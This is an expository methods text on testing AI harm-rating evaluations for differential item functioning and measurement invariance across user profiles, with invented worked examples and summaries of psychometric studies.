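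In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) split their data this way to study model rankings. They used right-or-wrong answers from thousands of models on five benchmarks, and their groups were five model families, including Llama and Qwen. They divided the models into two halves, with no publisher in both. Using one half of the models, they measured how much each item favoured some families over others after adjusting for ability. They kept the 50% of items with the least DIF, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and used these items to score the other half of the models. Then they swapped the two halves of the models and repeated the process.

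The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. The researchers then looked at pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point. This table shows how often the order of such a pair reversed, compared with random item sets of the same size and mix:

| Benchmark | Low-DIF items | Random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
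| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, choosing low-DIF items reversed the order of close pairs much more often than shortening the test at random did. Part of the effect was unrelated to family, since close pairs within one family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than with random items. No family gained on every benchmark.

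Zheng and Yang call the selected items anchors, but they used them to compute scores, not to put groups on a common scale. Their study therefore doesn't test any of the methods above. It does show that small differences between models can depend on which items an evaluator trusts. The item effects also carried over only partly from one half to the other. Of the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, between 31.5% and 38.5% were also in the top 20% in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. With far fewer models, an evaluator of harm ratings is likely to find automatically chosen anchors even less stable.

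### What could anchor a harm rating

Content that is plainly harmless, or that would badly hurt anyone, has a drawback as an anchor, though it seems an obvious choice. Nearly every run gives a library's opening hours the lowest rating and advice to drink drain cleaner the highest, whoever the user is.

Suppose there are 200 independent runs per group, and a profile raises the log odds of a flag by 0.6. These are the flags to expect on an item that reference-group runs rarely flag and on one that they flag half the time:

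| Reference group's flag rate | Flags, reference group | Flags, focal group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | about 4 |
| 50% | 100 | about 129 |

The gap in the first row can't be distinguished from chance. If both groups had the same flag rate, the standard error of the gap in log odds would be about 1.0 for the rare item and 0.2 for the other. An evaluator who used the rare item as the only anchor would carry its error into every other item's estimated shift. Items that almost everyone flags have the same problem.

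Automatic selection makes this worse, because ranking items by smallest test statistic favours those whose shifts are hard to measure. It would rank the rare item above the other one even though both have the same shift. *Language, literacy, and sensory impairments and missing cognitive test scores*, a study of cognitive tests in China, used a better rule. The researchers set aside the items that showed DIF, chose the most discriminating of the rest, and tested those again. For harm ratings, it would also help to use only anchors that are flagged in about 20% to 80% of runs in each group.

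Items in the middle of the scale are harder to justify as anchors. Advice is often rated as moderately harmful because its danger depends on who follows it. Even the password advice may be worse for a user of 75, who may have more savings to lose and less time to earn them back. Small losses of property are safer candidates. Leaving a $100 bicycle unlocked risks an equally serious loss for both users, as long as their profiles give them the same income. A five-point scale also helps, because raters may still vary between 1, 2 and 3 on an item they would almost never mark as harmful on a yes/no scale.

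The best anchors depend on which groups are being compared. To compare Muslim and non-religious users, the evaluator could use moderately risky advice about ladders, used cars and perhaps sleeping pills, but not advice about fasting or alcohol. The anchors should resemble the other items in length and style so they don't stand out to the model.

Once the ratings are in, the evaluator can compare the anchors in pairs. If one anchor's shift clearly differs from the rest, the evaluator should replace that anchor or find a good explanation for the difference. If the shifts are all similar, the anchors may all be sound, or the profile may have moved them all by the same amount. No choice of anchors can rule out the second possibility, so the expectation table needs its row for the raw average.

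### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced a way for survey researchers to build anchors instead of finding them. King and colleagues wanted to compare how much say people in different countries have in their government, but people may use words like "a lot of say" differently. So they also asked everyone to rate several invented people in short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. Since the descriptions are the same everywhere, differences in how respondents rate them should show how people use the scale. Chinese respondents had reported more say than Mexican respondents, but adjusting for differences in scale use reversed that order.

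For harm ratings, a vignette could describe advice given to a third person whose age, health and finances are stated in full. The model rates the vignettes and the reply to the user under the same profile. In this invented example, there are three vignettes of increasing danger:

| | User aged 35 | User aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild vignette | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate vignette | 3 | 4 |
| Severe vignette | 4 | 5 |
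| Sleeping-pill reply | 2 | 4 |

The reply's rating rises by two points, while each vignette's rating rises by only one. King and colleagues' simplest adjustment replaces the reply's rating with its place among the vignettes. The reply is level with the mild vignette for the 35-year-old user and with the moderate one for the 75-year-old. The model therefore rates the pill as more harmful to the older user, even allowing for its stricter use of the scale. In a DIF analysis, the vignettes would serve as anchors, with their shifts set to zero.

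The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means raters use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the case of interest. Vignette equivalence means raters in every group understand each vignette as describing the same level of the construct, apart from random error.

Response consistency is doubtful for a model that has a profile of its user. Developers train chatbots to look after the person they are talking to, so a profile may make a model more protective of that person without changing how it rates advice to other people. The vignette ratings would then stay the same, and the whole increase would look like a change in the item. The evaluator can check for this by making the person in a vignette the user. If the same advice to the same healthy woman of 40 gets a 3 when she appears in a vignette and a 4 when she is the user, the model isn't consistent.

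Vignette equivalence is easier to protect when the group is the recipient. If a vignette mentions only "a person", a model that has just been given the profile of a 75-year-old user may rate it as if that person were old too, so the vignette should give an age. The model should also rank the vignettes in the same order of danger for every profile. Different rankings would be evidence against equivalence, although matching rankings wouldn't prove it.

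The assumption is less plausible when the model has to rate as a member of the group. Women and men may disagree about how harmful an insult in a vignette is, and the adjustment would treat that disagreement as a difference in how they use the scale.

A cautious evaluator could use both four to eight anchors chosen by content, some of them vignettes, and a minimum-L1 analysis of the whole set. If the two resulting scales differ by 0.1, the choice between them hardly matters. If they differ by 0.8, as in the five-item example, the report should give every item's shift on both scales and rely mainly on the comparisons between pairs.

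## Testing single items, with a worked example

With a matching score and a set of anchors, the evaluator can test each item for differential item functioning (DIF). Take a reply that recommends a two-day fast, rated for users aged 35 (the reference group) and 75 (the focal group). This invented example has 200 independent rating runs per group, sorted into three strata by rest score, the number of other items each run flagged:

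| Rest score | Flags, aged 35 | Flags, aged 75 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 16 of 80 (20%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 2.15 |
| middle | 40 of 80 (50%) | 54 of 80 (68%) | 2.08 |
| high | 32 of 40 (80%) | 71 of 80 (89%) | 1.97 |
| all runs | 88 of 200 (44%) | 139 of 200 (70%) | 2.90 |

The raw odds ratio, 2.90, is higher than the ratio in any stratum. Runs for 75-year-old users also flag more of the other items, so 80 of them fall in the high stratum, compared with 40 for 35-year-old users. This overall difference in caution is called impact, and it inflates the raw ratio.

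The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the strata into one matched ratio:

odds ratio = Σ (F₁ × R₀ / N) / Σ (F₀ × R₁ / N)

F₁ and F₀ are the numbers of focal-group runs in a stratum that do and don't flag the item, R₁ and R₀ are the same counts for the reference group, and N is the total number of runs in the stratum. In the low stratum, the top term is 14 × 64 / 120 = 7.47 and the bottom term is 26 × 16 / 120 = 3.47. Over all three strata, the ratio is

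(7.47 + 13.50 + 4.73) / (3.47 + 6.50 + 2.40) = 25.70 / 12.37 = 2.08

At the same rest score, the odds of a flag are therefore about twice as high for users aged 75. A stratum with runs from only one group adds zero to both sums, so it has no effect.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, the evaluator calculates how many flags the focal group would be expected to have if age made no difference within strata. The expected count is 125.7, and the actual count is 139. The test statistic is the gap between them, reduced by a small correction of 0.5, then squared and divided by the gap's variance: (13.33 − 0.5)² / 18.07 = 9.1. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 9.1 gives a p-value of about 0.003.

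### Is the difference large?

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, converts the log odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty by multiplying it by 2.35. The fasting reply scores 2.35 × ln(2.08) = 1.72, with a standard error of 0.55. The positive sign means the focal group flags the item more often. In an exam, it would mean the focal group found the question easier.

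ETS then sorts items into three classes, which Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, defines as follows, ignoring the sign:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| A (little or no DIF) | below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B (small to moderate) | everything else |
| C (large) | 1.5 or more, and significantly above 1 |

The US national school assessment uses essentially the same rules, according to the National Center for Education Statistics page *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) converts the limits into odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89. If the reference group flags an item 50% of the time, the focal group would flag it about 60% of the time at the first limit and 65% at the second.

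The fasting reply's value of 1.72 is large enough for class C, but it is not significantly greater than 1, which class C also requires. It is 0.72 above 1, or 1.3 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645. The value is significantly different from 0, so the item goes into class B. The same percentages from about 320 runs per group would put it in class C.

In *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, Zwick (2012) found that the C rule often had low detection rates for items with large DIF, even in large samples. If the fasting reply's true value were exactly 1.72, the rule would put it in class C in only about 37% of studies of this size.

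Small samples can also make items without DIF appear to have a large amount of it. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues with at most 200 people per group, about 5% of the items without DIF showed a significant difference, and most of those differences were estimated to be large, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample. With 10,000 people per group and substantial DIF elsewhere in the test, 36% of the items without DIF showed a significant difference, but the estimated differences were negligible. The classes are therefore most useful in large samples, where tiny differences become significant.

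Three strata may also be too few to match runs closely. Suppose an item has no DIF, but one stratum contains two kinds of run, which flag the item 30% and 60% of the time. If three quarters of the reference runs are of the 30% kind and three quarters of the focal runs are of the 60% kind, the groups' flag rates in that stratum are 37.5% and 52.5%. This difference in mix alone gives an odds ratio of 1.84, or 1.43 on the ETS scale. Some of the fasting reply's 1.72 could come from this kind of poor matching. The evaluator should repeat the test with narrower strata, as far as the number of runs allows.

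Test assemblers at ETS prefer class A questions, and they may use a class C question only if the test needs it and they document why the DIF is not bias. Zieky stresses that no statistic can show whether a question is biased. For the fasting reply, the evaluator would check the expectation table, which might well predict a higher rating at 75.

### A gap that changes direction

The Mantel-Haenszel method averages over the strata, so it can miss non-uniform DIF. In another invented example, a model rates a reply about the maximum dose of a painkiller for a teacher and for a nurse, with 100 runs per group in each stratum:

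| Rest score | Flags, teacher | Flags, nurse | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 20% | 40% | 2.67 |
| middle | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| high | 80% | 60% | 0.38 |

The matched odds ratio is exactly 1, which would put the item in class A, even though the user's job changes the flag rate by 20 percentage points in two of the three strata.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the log odds of a flag as

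β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

where S is the matching score and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. β₂ is the gap between groups at a score of zero, and β₃ shows how much the gap changes for each extra point. The evaluator should shift the scores so that zero is a typical value, since otherwise β₂ may describe runs that don't exist.

The evaluator first fits the model with only the score, then adds the group term, and then adds the group-by-score term. A likelihood-ratio test compares each model with the one before it. Its statistic is twice the increase in log-likelihood, and the cutoff for one added term is again 3.84. A significant group term in the second model indicates uniform DIF, and a significant group-by-score term in the third indicates non-uniform DIF.

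If the three strata have scores of −1, 0 and 1, the painkiller reply has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −0.98. Adding the group-by-score term gives a test statistic of 19.3, far above the critical value of 3.84. For the fasting reply, the same regression gives β₂ = 0.73, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel log odds ratio, and β₃ = −0.04.

An evaluator who prefers to keep the strata can add a test for a trend in the odds ratios across strata. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, combined such a test with Mantel-Haenszel and found good power and few false alarms in simulations. Both the trend test and logistic regression test for a gap that steadily rises or falls with the score. They can miss a gap that is positive at both ends of the scale and negative in the middle, so the evaluator should also plot the flag rates.

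For logistic regression, researchers often measure the size of DIF by the increase in R², a measure of how well the model fits. Under a common rule, an increase below 0.035 is negligible. When Cichrová and colleagues tested this rule on simulated items, it correctly classified only 27% of items with uniform DIF and 9% of those with non-uniform DIF. They propose much lower limits for moderate DIF, 0.010 for uniform and 0.002 for non-uniform. With these limits, and similarly lowered ones for large DIF, the shares classified correctly rose to 63% and 42%, so many items were still misclassified.

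The choice of measure matters in real data too. They also analysed a health survey of about 180,000 adolescents, comparing 15-year-olds with 11-year-olds. Under the older limits, the question about sleeping difficulties had negligible DIF by R², moderate DIF by the difference in percentages, and large DIF by Mantel-Haenszel. A report on harm ratings should therefore give the matched flag rates as well as a DIF class.

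### Ratings on a five- or seven-point scale

Ordinal logistic regression extends the method to five- and seven-point ratings. A five-point scale has four thresholds: at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. Using the notation of Wallin and Huang, the log odds of a rating of at least r are

aθ − κᵣ + δᵣ

where κᵣ sets how hard the threshold is to reach and δᵣ is the focal group's shift at that threshold. The simplest version, called proportional odds, assumes the same shift at every threshold. Here are invented percentages for runs with the same θ:

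| Rating | Reference group | Focal group, shift of 0.6 everywhere | Focal group, shift of 0.6 at the first threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 2 | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| at least 3 | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| at least 4 | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% | 10% |

In the last column, the model is more likely to rate something at least slightly harmful for the focal group, but no more likely to rate it seriously harmful. An evaluator who counted only ratings of 3 or more as flags would see no DIF. An evaluator who assumed proportional odds would find a single moderate shift, which would be wrong at every threshold.

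Real questionnaires often violate the assumption. *The equivalence of measures on the Connectedness to Nature Scale*, which compared Spanish and American respondents, found that only three of the scale's items met it and let the effects differ between thresholds for the others. For item 5, adding the group terms improved the fit statistic by 44.6, against a cutoff of 9.5 for four added terms. Adding the group-by-score terms then improved it by only 3.7. The item therefore had uniform DIF in the sense that the gap between groups didn't depend on the score, though it could differ between thresholds.

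The matching score can also be an estimated trait. The *lordif* software (Choi, Gibbons and Crane, 2011) estimates each respondent's trait, tests the items with ordinal regressions, gives the flagged items separate curves for each group, and estimates the traits again. It repeats these steps until two rounds flag the same items. As with stepwise anchor selection, the set of flagged items may be wrong even when it has stopped changing.

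Adding response categories helps only a little. *A Simulation Study to Assess the Effect of the Number of Response Categories* (Allahyari, Jafari and Bagheri, 2016) reports simulations of a ten-item scale in which going from three categories to five raised the power to detect uniform DIF by about 8%. But power stayed below 36% when the two groups' traits were strongly skewed in opposite directions. A harm-rating study could have this problem if one profile moves most ratings towards 1 and the other towards 5.

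### Bundles of items

SIBTEST compares average ratings directly instead of using odds. For each rest score, the evaluator subtracts the reference group's average from the focal group's, then averages these gaps, giving more weight to scores with more runs. The three gaps for the fasting reply are 15, 17.5 and 8.75 percentage points, so the result is

0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.3 × 8.75 = 14.1 points

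This leaves out the correction for measurement error in the rest score, which the full method includes. The traditional limits are 5.9 points for moderate DIF and 8.8 for large. Cichrová and colleagues suggest 8.5 and 12.2 instead, but only for samples of at least 500 per group, because the measure is unreliable in smaller ones. The fasting reply is above both sets of limits.

The method can also test a bundle of items, such as the ten replies about sedating drugs suggested earlier. The bundle's total replaces the single rating, and the evaluator matches runs on the items outside the bundle. If the flag rate rises on five replies and falls by the same amount on the other five, the changes cancel out in the total. The evaluator should therefore bundle items only if the expectation table lists the same direction of change for all of them.

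Ordinary SIBTEST also fails to flag the painkiller reply, because its gaps of +20, 0 and −20 points average to zero. A version called crossing SIBTEST estimates the score at which the gap changes sign and reverses the sign on one side of that score, which makes the average 13.3 points. In their simulations, Cichrová and colleagues found the crossing version's size estimates too variable to classify with fewer than 1,000 people per group.

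### Tests based on item curves

Item response models provide another likelihood-ratio test. The evaluator fits one model in which an item has the same curve in both groups, and a second model in which its slope and intercept can differ. The anchor items keep the same curves in both models. If the second model fits much better, the item has DIF. This test can detect uniform and non-uniform DIF together, and it can use runs with some missing ratings.

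Testing for two differences at once raises the cutoff from 3.84 to 5.99. If an item has only uniform DIF, letting the slope differ between groups improves the fit little, and the higher cutoff makes the shift harder to detect. Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014) confirmed by simulation that Mantel-Haenszel has more power to detect uniform DIF (*Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection*).

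The curve may also have the wrong shape. If two groups have different average traits, a poorly fitting curve will be wrong by different amounts for each group, and the difference will look like DIF. Wallin and Huang describe work on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, in which some of the apparent DIF disappeared when the researchers allowed asymmetric curves.

For yes/no ratings and a few hundred runs, logistic regression is a sensible main test, reported alongside the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. Item response models need more data, and no test can make up for a very small study. The US national assessment's guideline is 700 pupils in the larger group and 300 in the smaller, according to NCES. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* cites a 1992 simulation which suggested that a sample of 200 is enough only if the evaluator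 just needs to detect severe DIF.

### Testing many items

An evaluator who runs independent tests on 20 sound items at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, according to *Item-Focussed Trees for the Detection of Differential Item Functioning* (2016). Dividing the 5% by the number of items keeps that chance below 5%, but the evaluator can then flag an item only if its p-value is below 0.0025, and so will miss more real DIF.

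The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false flags among all flags. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The evaluator then flags the largest p-value below its own limit, along with every smaller one.

Suppose the six smallest p-values are these, and the other 14 are all above 0.05:

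| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | yes |
| 2 (fasting reply) | 0.003 | 0.005 | yes |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0075 | yes |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.010 | no |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | no |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.015 | no |

All six would count as DIF without any correction, but only the first would with the strictest correction. Chen and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to a 32-item scale from a personality questionnaire, and it selected four items. A penalised method that doesn't control the false discovery rate selected the same four and four more.

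Simulated cutoffs are useful when the usual formulas may not hold. The evaluator fits a model without DIF to the real ratings, generates perhaps 1,000 artificial data sets from it, and runs the same tests on each. Setting the cutoff at the value an item exceeds in only 1% of those data sets gives the test a 1% false-alarm rate under that model. Schalet, Kaat and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Item Functioning by Language for PROMIS Physical Function*, did this for 19 health questions in English, German and Dutch, alongside the conventional R² cutoff of 0.02. To limit the chance of *any* false flag, the evaluator can base the cutoff on the largest statistic in each artificial data set, as the HarmBench audit did.

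A simulation can also show whether a study is likely to miss real differences. *Gaining Insights into Group-Level Course Difficulty via Differential Course Functioning* (2024) tested whether university courses were harder for some groups of students, and used simulated data to estimate how often its tests would detect a real difference. Without such a check, a study that flags no items might simply have had too few runs.

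None of these corrections accounts for clustered runs on its own. Suppose each group's 200 runs on the fasting reply came from 20 separate conversations, with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.2 within a conversation. The design effect would be 2.8, and the standard error would grow from 0.55 to about 0.92. The value of 1.72 would no longer differ significantly from 0, so the item would move from class B to class A. The evaluator can account for clustering by resampling whole conversations instead of single runs, or by using a hierarchical regression with a separate term for each conversation.

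### People, chatbots and negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which there should be no real effect. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used one to check its DIF tests, which looked for exam questions that chatbots answer unusually well or badly compared with people who have the same overall score. The chemistry exam had 22 questions, answered by 931 school students. The mathematics exam, used for university entrance, had 40 questions and more than 4,800 test takers. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each took both exams 20 times.

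Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 of the 62 questions, and logistic regression flagged 20. The researchers then replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people and repeated the tests 50 times for each exam. Any flag in these placebo comparisons had to be false. They concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy and recommended logistic regression.

Their counts don't support that conclusion well. Mantel-Haenszel produced 67 false flags in 2,000 placebo tests on the mathematics exam and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry exam, or 3.4% and 2.5%. These rates are not high for tests at the 5% level. Logistic regression produced no false flags in mathematics, partly because the researchers also required an increase in R² of at least 0.035, a requirement that can also hide real DIF. In chemistry, its false-flag rate was about 3%, similar to that of Mantel-Haenszel.

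The control was more useful for finding unstable questions. About four fifths of logistic regression's false flags in chemistry came from three questions, each flagged in at least eight of the 50 comparisons. More than 90% of the students had answered these questions correctly, and the answers were almost unrelated to the students' scores on the rest of the exam. The researchers therefore recommend testing only questions whose correlation with the rest of the exam is at least 0.20. For harm ratings, a similar rule would remove items flagged in almost every run or almost none.

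The two methods also disagreed about whether the chatbots did better or worse than expected on all 20 questions that both flagged, a problem the placebo tests couldn't detect. Random noise would hardly produce 20 reversals out of 20. More likely, someone swapped the group labels or inverted the odds ratio in one analysis. The logistic results look right, because on one chemistry question 92% of students and only 48% of chatbot runs were correct, although the chatbots did slightly better on the exam overall. Mantel-Haenszel reportedly showed a chatbot advantage on that question. An evaluator can catch such mistakes with a positive control, which means adding a known shift to one item and checking that the test reports it in the right direction.

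The placebo groups consisted of separate people, while the chatbot group consisted of repeated runs of six models, so the control couldn't show how many false flags came from clustering. It also couldn't test the matching, because randomly chosen people, unlike the chatbots, have much the same spread of ability as the other people.

For harm ratings, the evaluator can build a better control by splitting the runs for users of 35 into two fake groups, assigning whole models or conversations to one group or the other to keep the clustering. To test the matching, they can choose more high-scoring runs for one fake group until its rest scores resemble those of the real runs for users of 75. If sound items then show DIF, the strata are probably too wide.

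### Several groups and combinations of groups

Comparing every pair of groups can take too many tests. Five religions make ten pairs, so a set of 20 items requires 200 tests. It is better to start by testing each item once for whether *any* group differs. In logistic regression, the evaluator adds a term for each group except the reference group and tests these terms together, then compares pairs only for the flagged items. Age can enter the regression as a number, so it doesn't need to be split into groups. Tree methods search for the age at which an item's behaviour changes, but the significance test must then allow for all the ages tried.

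Some DIF may affect only people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose the log odds of flagging a reply are 0.3 higher for an older user of no religion, and 0.2 higher for a younger Muslim user, than for a younger user of no religion. If the shift for an older Muslim user is 0.5, the separate effects of age and religion explain it. If the shift is 1.1, an extra 0.6 comes from the combination. Wallin and Huang call only this extra effect intersectional DIF. In the regression, it is the coefficient of an age-by-religion term when age and religion are also included as separate terms.

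Comparing only older with younger users, and Muslim with non-religious users, could miss this effect or spread it over both comparisons. But with equal numbers of runs in the four combinations, the extra effect has about twice the standard error of the average age effect, so estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many runs.

Three age bands, two sexes and five religions make 30 combinations, and some may have few runs. Wallin and Huang describe a hierarchical model that first uses the separate effects of age, sex and religion to predict each combination's shift, then estimates how far the shift departs from that prediction. The model pulls estimates more strongly towards the prediction for combinations with few runs. This makes those estimates more stable, but it can also hide a real effect in one of those combinations.

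### Effects on a total score

Developers often use a total or average across items, and DIF on single items may or may not affect it. For runs with the same θ, the difference between groups in the expected number of flags is the sum of the differences in flag rates:

total difference = Σ [P(flag | θ, focal group) − P(flag | θ, reference group)]

In an invented example, the flag rate for 75-year-old users is 17 percentage points higher than for 35-year-olds on the fasting reply, and 17 points lower on advice to put off saving for retirement. These differences cancel in the total, but a filter that uses the ratings one at a time would still treat the two ages differently on both replies.

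Small differences can also add up. Suppose ten items in a set of 20 each have a shift of 0.3 in log odds for users aged 75, and the other ten are sound anchors. The shift is 0.7 on the ETS scale, so every item is in class A. If the reference group flags each of the ten items half the time, the focal group flags each about 57% of the time, which adds about 0.74 flags to the total. An evaluator who discarded every class A result before looking at the total would miss this difference. If a developer gives some items more weight, differences on those items have a larger effect on the total.

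## Testing the whole rating scale and the rater

Developers who use a total or average score need the whole rating scale to work the same way in every group. For example, a form might have five questions about a piece of advice: whether it could injure the reader, how likely that is, how hard the danger is to notice, how long the damage would last, and how much it would cost to repair. A model answers each question from 1 to 5, for readers aged 35 and 75. The latent trait, θ, is now the harmfulness of the advice to that reader.

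The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models:

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

F is the distribution of the ratings X, and g is the group. If two pieces of advice are equally harmful to their readers, their ratings should have the same distribution whether the reader is 35 or 75. Higher average ratings for 75-year-old readers don't violate the definition if the advice is more harmful to them.

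### Four steps

Researchers usually test invariance with multiple-group factor analysis, which describes each answer as

rating = intercept + loading × θ + residual

The loading is how much the expected rating rises per unit of θ, the intercept is the expected rating when θ is zero, and the residual is everything else, including chance. The evaluator fits this model to both groups at once, then adds one requirement at a time and checks whether the fit gets much worse.

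| Step | What must be equal | What the evaluator can't compare if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| configural | which questions measure which trait | scores of any kind |
| metric | loadings | differences between texts, or links with other measures |
| scalar | intercepts | average harmfulness |
| strict | variance of the residuals | spread of raw scores, or shares above a cutoff |

Suppose that at age 35 all five answers rise and fall together, while at 75 the questions about injury and the question about cost measure two separate traits. The configural step then fails, and a total of 15 doesn't mean the same thing at both ages. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, either the form measures different things across groups or different questions measure the same thing, and scores can't be compared in either case.

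The metric step fails if, for example, the question about lasting damage has a loading of 1 for 35-year-old readers and 0.5 for 75-year-old readers. Two pieces of advice that are 2 units apart in harmfulness then get ratings 2 points apart for the younger readers and 1 point apart for the older ones. The evaluator can't compare how steeply the scores rise with doctors' ratings across the groups, because, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains, such comparisons require equal loadings. A loading can also fall just because nearly all the ratings for one group are already 4 or 5, which leaves them little room to vary.

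Comparing averages requires equal intercepts. With a loading of 1, an average gap of 0.8 on one question could come entirely from θ, or 0.3 could come from θ and 0.5 from the intercept, in which case the question has uniform DIF. But if age raised all five intercepts by 0.5, the scalar step would still pass. For the reason explained under anchor items, that change would look the same in the ratings as a real rise in harmfulness.

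Many researchers skip the last step because, as *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* notes, unequal residuals don't affect comparisons of latent averages. But they do affect how often a filter blocks replies. Suppose a reply has an expected score of 3 for readers aged 35 and 75, but the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 for the younger reader and 1 for the older one. If the errors are normally distributed, a filter that blocks scores above 4 will block about 2% of such replies for the younger reader and 16% for the older one.

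### Ordinal ratings and fit cutoffs

The equation above treats the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5. For ordinal ratings, the evaluator can instead assume that each answer reflects a continuous judgment, which four thresholds divide into five ratings. The thresholds then largely replace the intercepts. Wallin and Huang point out that loadings correspond to an item curve's discrimination and thresholds to its location.

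Researchers can use a chi-square test to judge whether a step has made the fit much worse, but in a large sample the test rejects invariance over trivial differences, so most also report fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the questions are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The RMSEA measures the misfit per degree of freedom, and the SRMR measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. The best value for both is 0.

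*Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* gives common limits. The CFI should fall by no more than 0.010, and the RMSEA should rise by no more than 0.015. The SRMR may rise by up to 0.030 at the metric step and 0.010 at the scalar step. *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18*, a German study of an 18-question distress form, compared men and women, starting with the thresholds. The CFI changed by 0.001 or less at every step, well within the limit.

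Researchers don't agree on these limits, and a lenient choice can hide a problem. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) found that studies reporting fit indices tended to claim higher levels of invariance. The indices summarise the whole model, so a large shift in one question may barely change them on a long form. *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (Hayduk, 2016) criticises researchers for testing the configural model too weakly. If that model fits badly, a small change in fit at the next step only means the next model fits about as badly. An evaluator should therefore check the configural model carefully and report the estimated shift for each question alongside the indices.

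### When only part of the scale is invariant

If one question fails, the evaluator can let its intercept differ between groups and keep the others equal. This is partial invariance, which Putnick and Bornstein found in about a third of the tests they reviewed. Suppose that all five loadings are 1, harmfulness is 0.3 higher at 75, and the intercept for lasting damage is 0.5 higher. The raw average is then 0.4 higher, because the intercept difference adds a fifth of 0.5, or 0.1. A model that lets that intercept differ recovers the true difference of 0.3.

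The questions that stay equal across groups serve as anchors. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites a rule that two questions with equal intercepts are enough for each trait, and a simulation in which comparisons stayed unbiased with up to 80% of the questions non-invariant. The researchers kept only two intercepts equal on their autonomy scale. This is reasonable if those two questions work the same way across groups, but the simulation can't establish that for a particular form. If the evaluator lets the intercepts of the sound questions differ and holds those of two faulty ones equal, the comparison will be wrong.

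Approximate invariance allows every question to shift slightly between groups. The evaluator assumes beforehand that these shifts come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a small standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, for example, about 95% of the shifts should lie within 0.2 of zero. This suits a form with many tiny differences in both directions. If every shift is 0.2 upwards, however, the analysis will tend to treat the shifts as a real difference in harmfulness. Wallin and Huang recommend checking how much the results depend on the assumed standard deviation.

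Researchers developed a third method, alignment, to compare many groups, such as the 30 combinations of age, sex and religion in the previous section. It sets the group averages and spreads so that a few questions have large group differences and many have negligible ones. The usual penalty is roughly the square root of each difference. One shift of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.89, while four shifts of 0.2 have a total penalty of 1.79, so alignment selects the single large shift. The median rule for anchors would give both a penalty of 0.8. Like that rule, alignment can give wrong results when most of the questions share the same shift.

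### Do tests built for people work on language models?

A form can also fail because it doesn't measure the same thing in language models as in people. Sühr and colleagues argue that a psychological test is calibrated on a particular population. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might display a number even though the robot has no pulse, and a model can likewise produce a personality score without having the trait that the test measures in people.

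Researchers gave GPT-4 a standard 60-question personality test 100 times. For a statement about being inventive, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, compared with 0.60 in a human sample. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers to that statement and 36% in people's. They had to drop 18 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

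One weakness of the experiment is that repeated runs of one model vary mostly by chance, so they may contain little variation in any trait, much as 100 tests of one person would. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that earlier work with varied personas also failed to find invariance.

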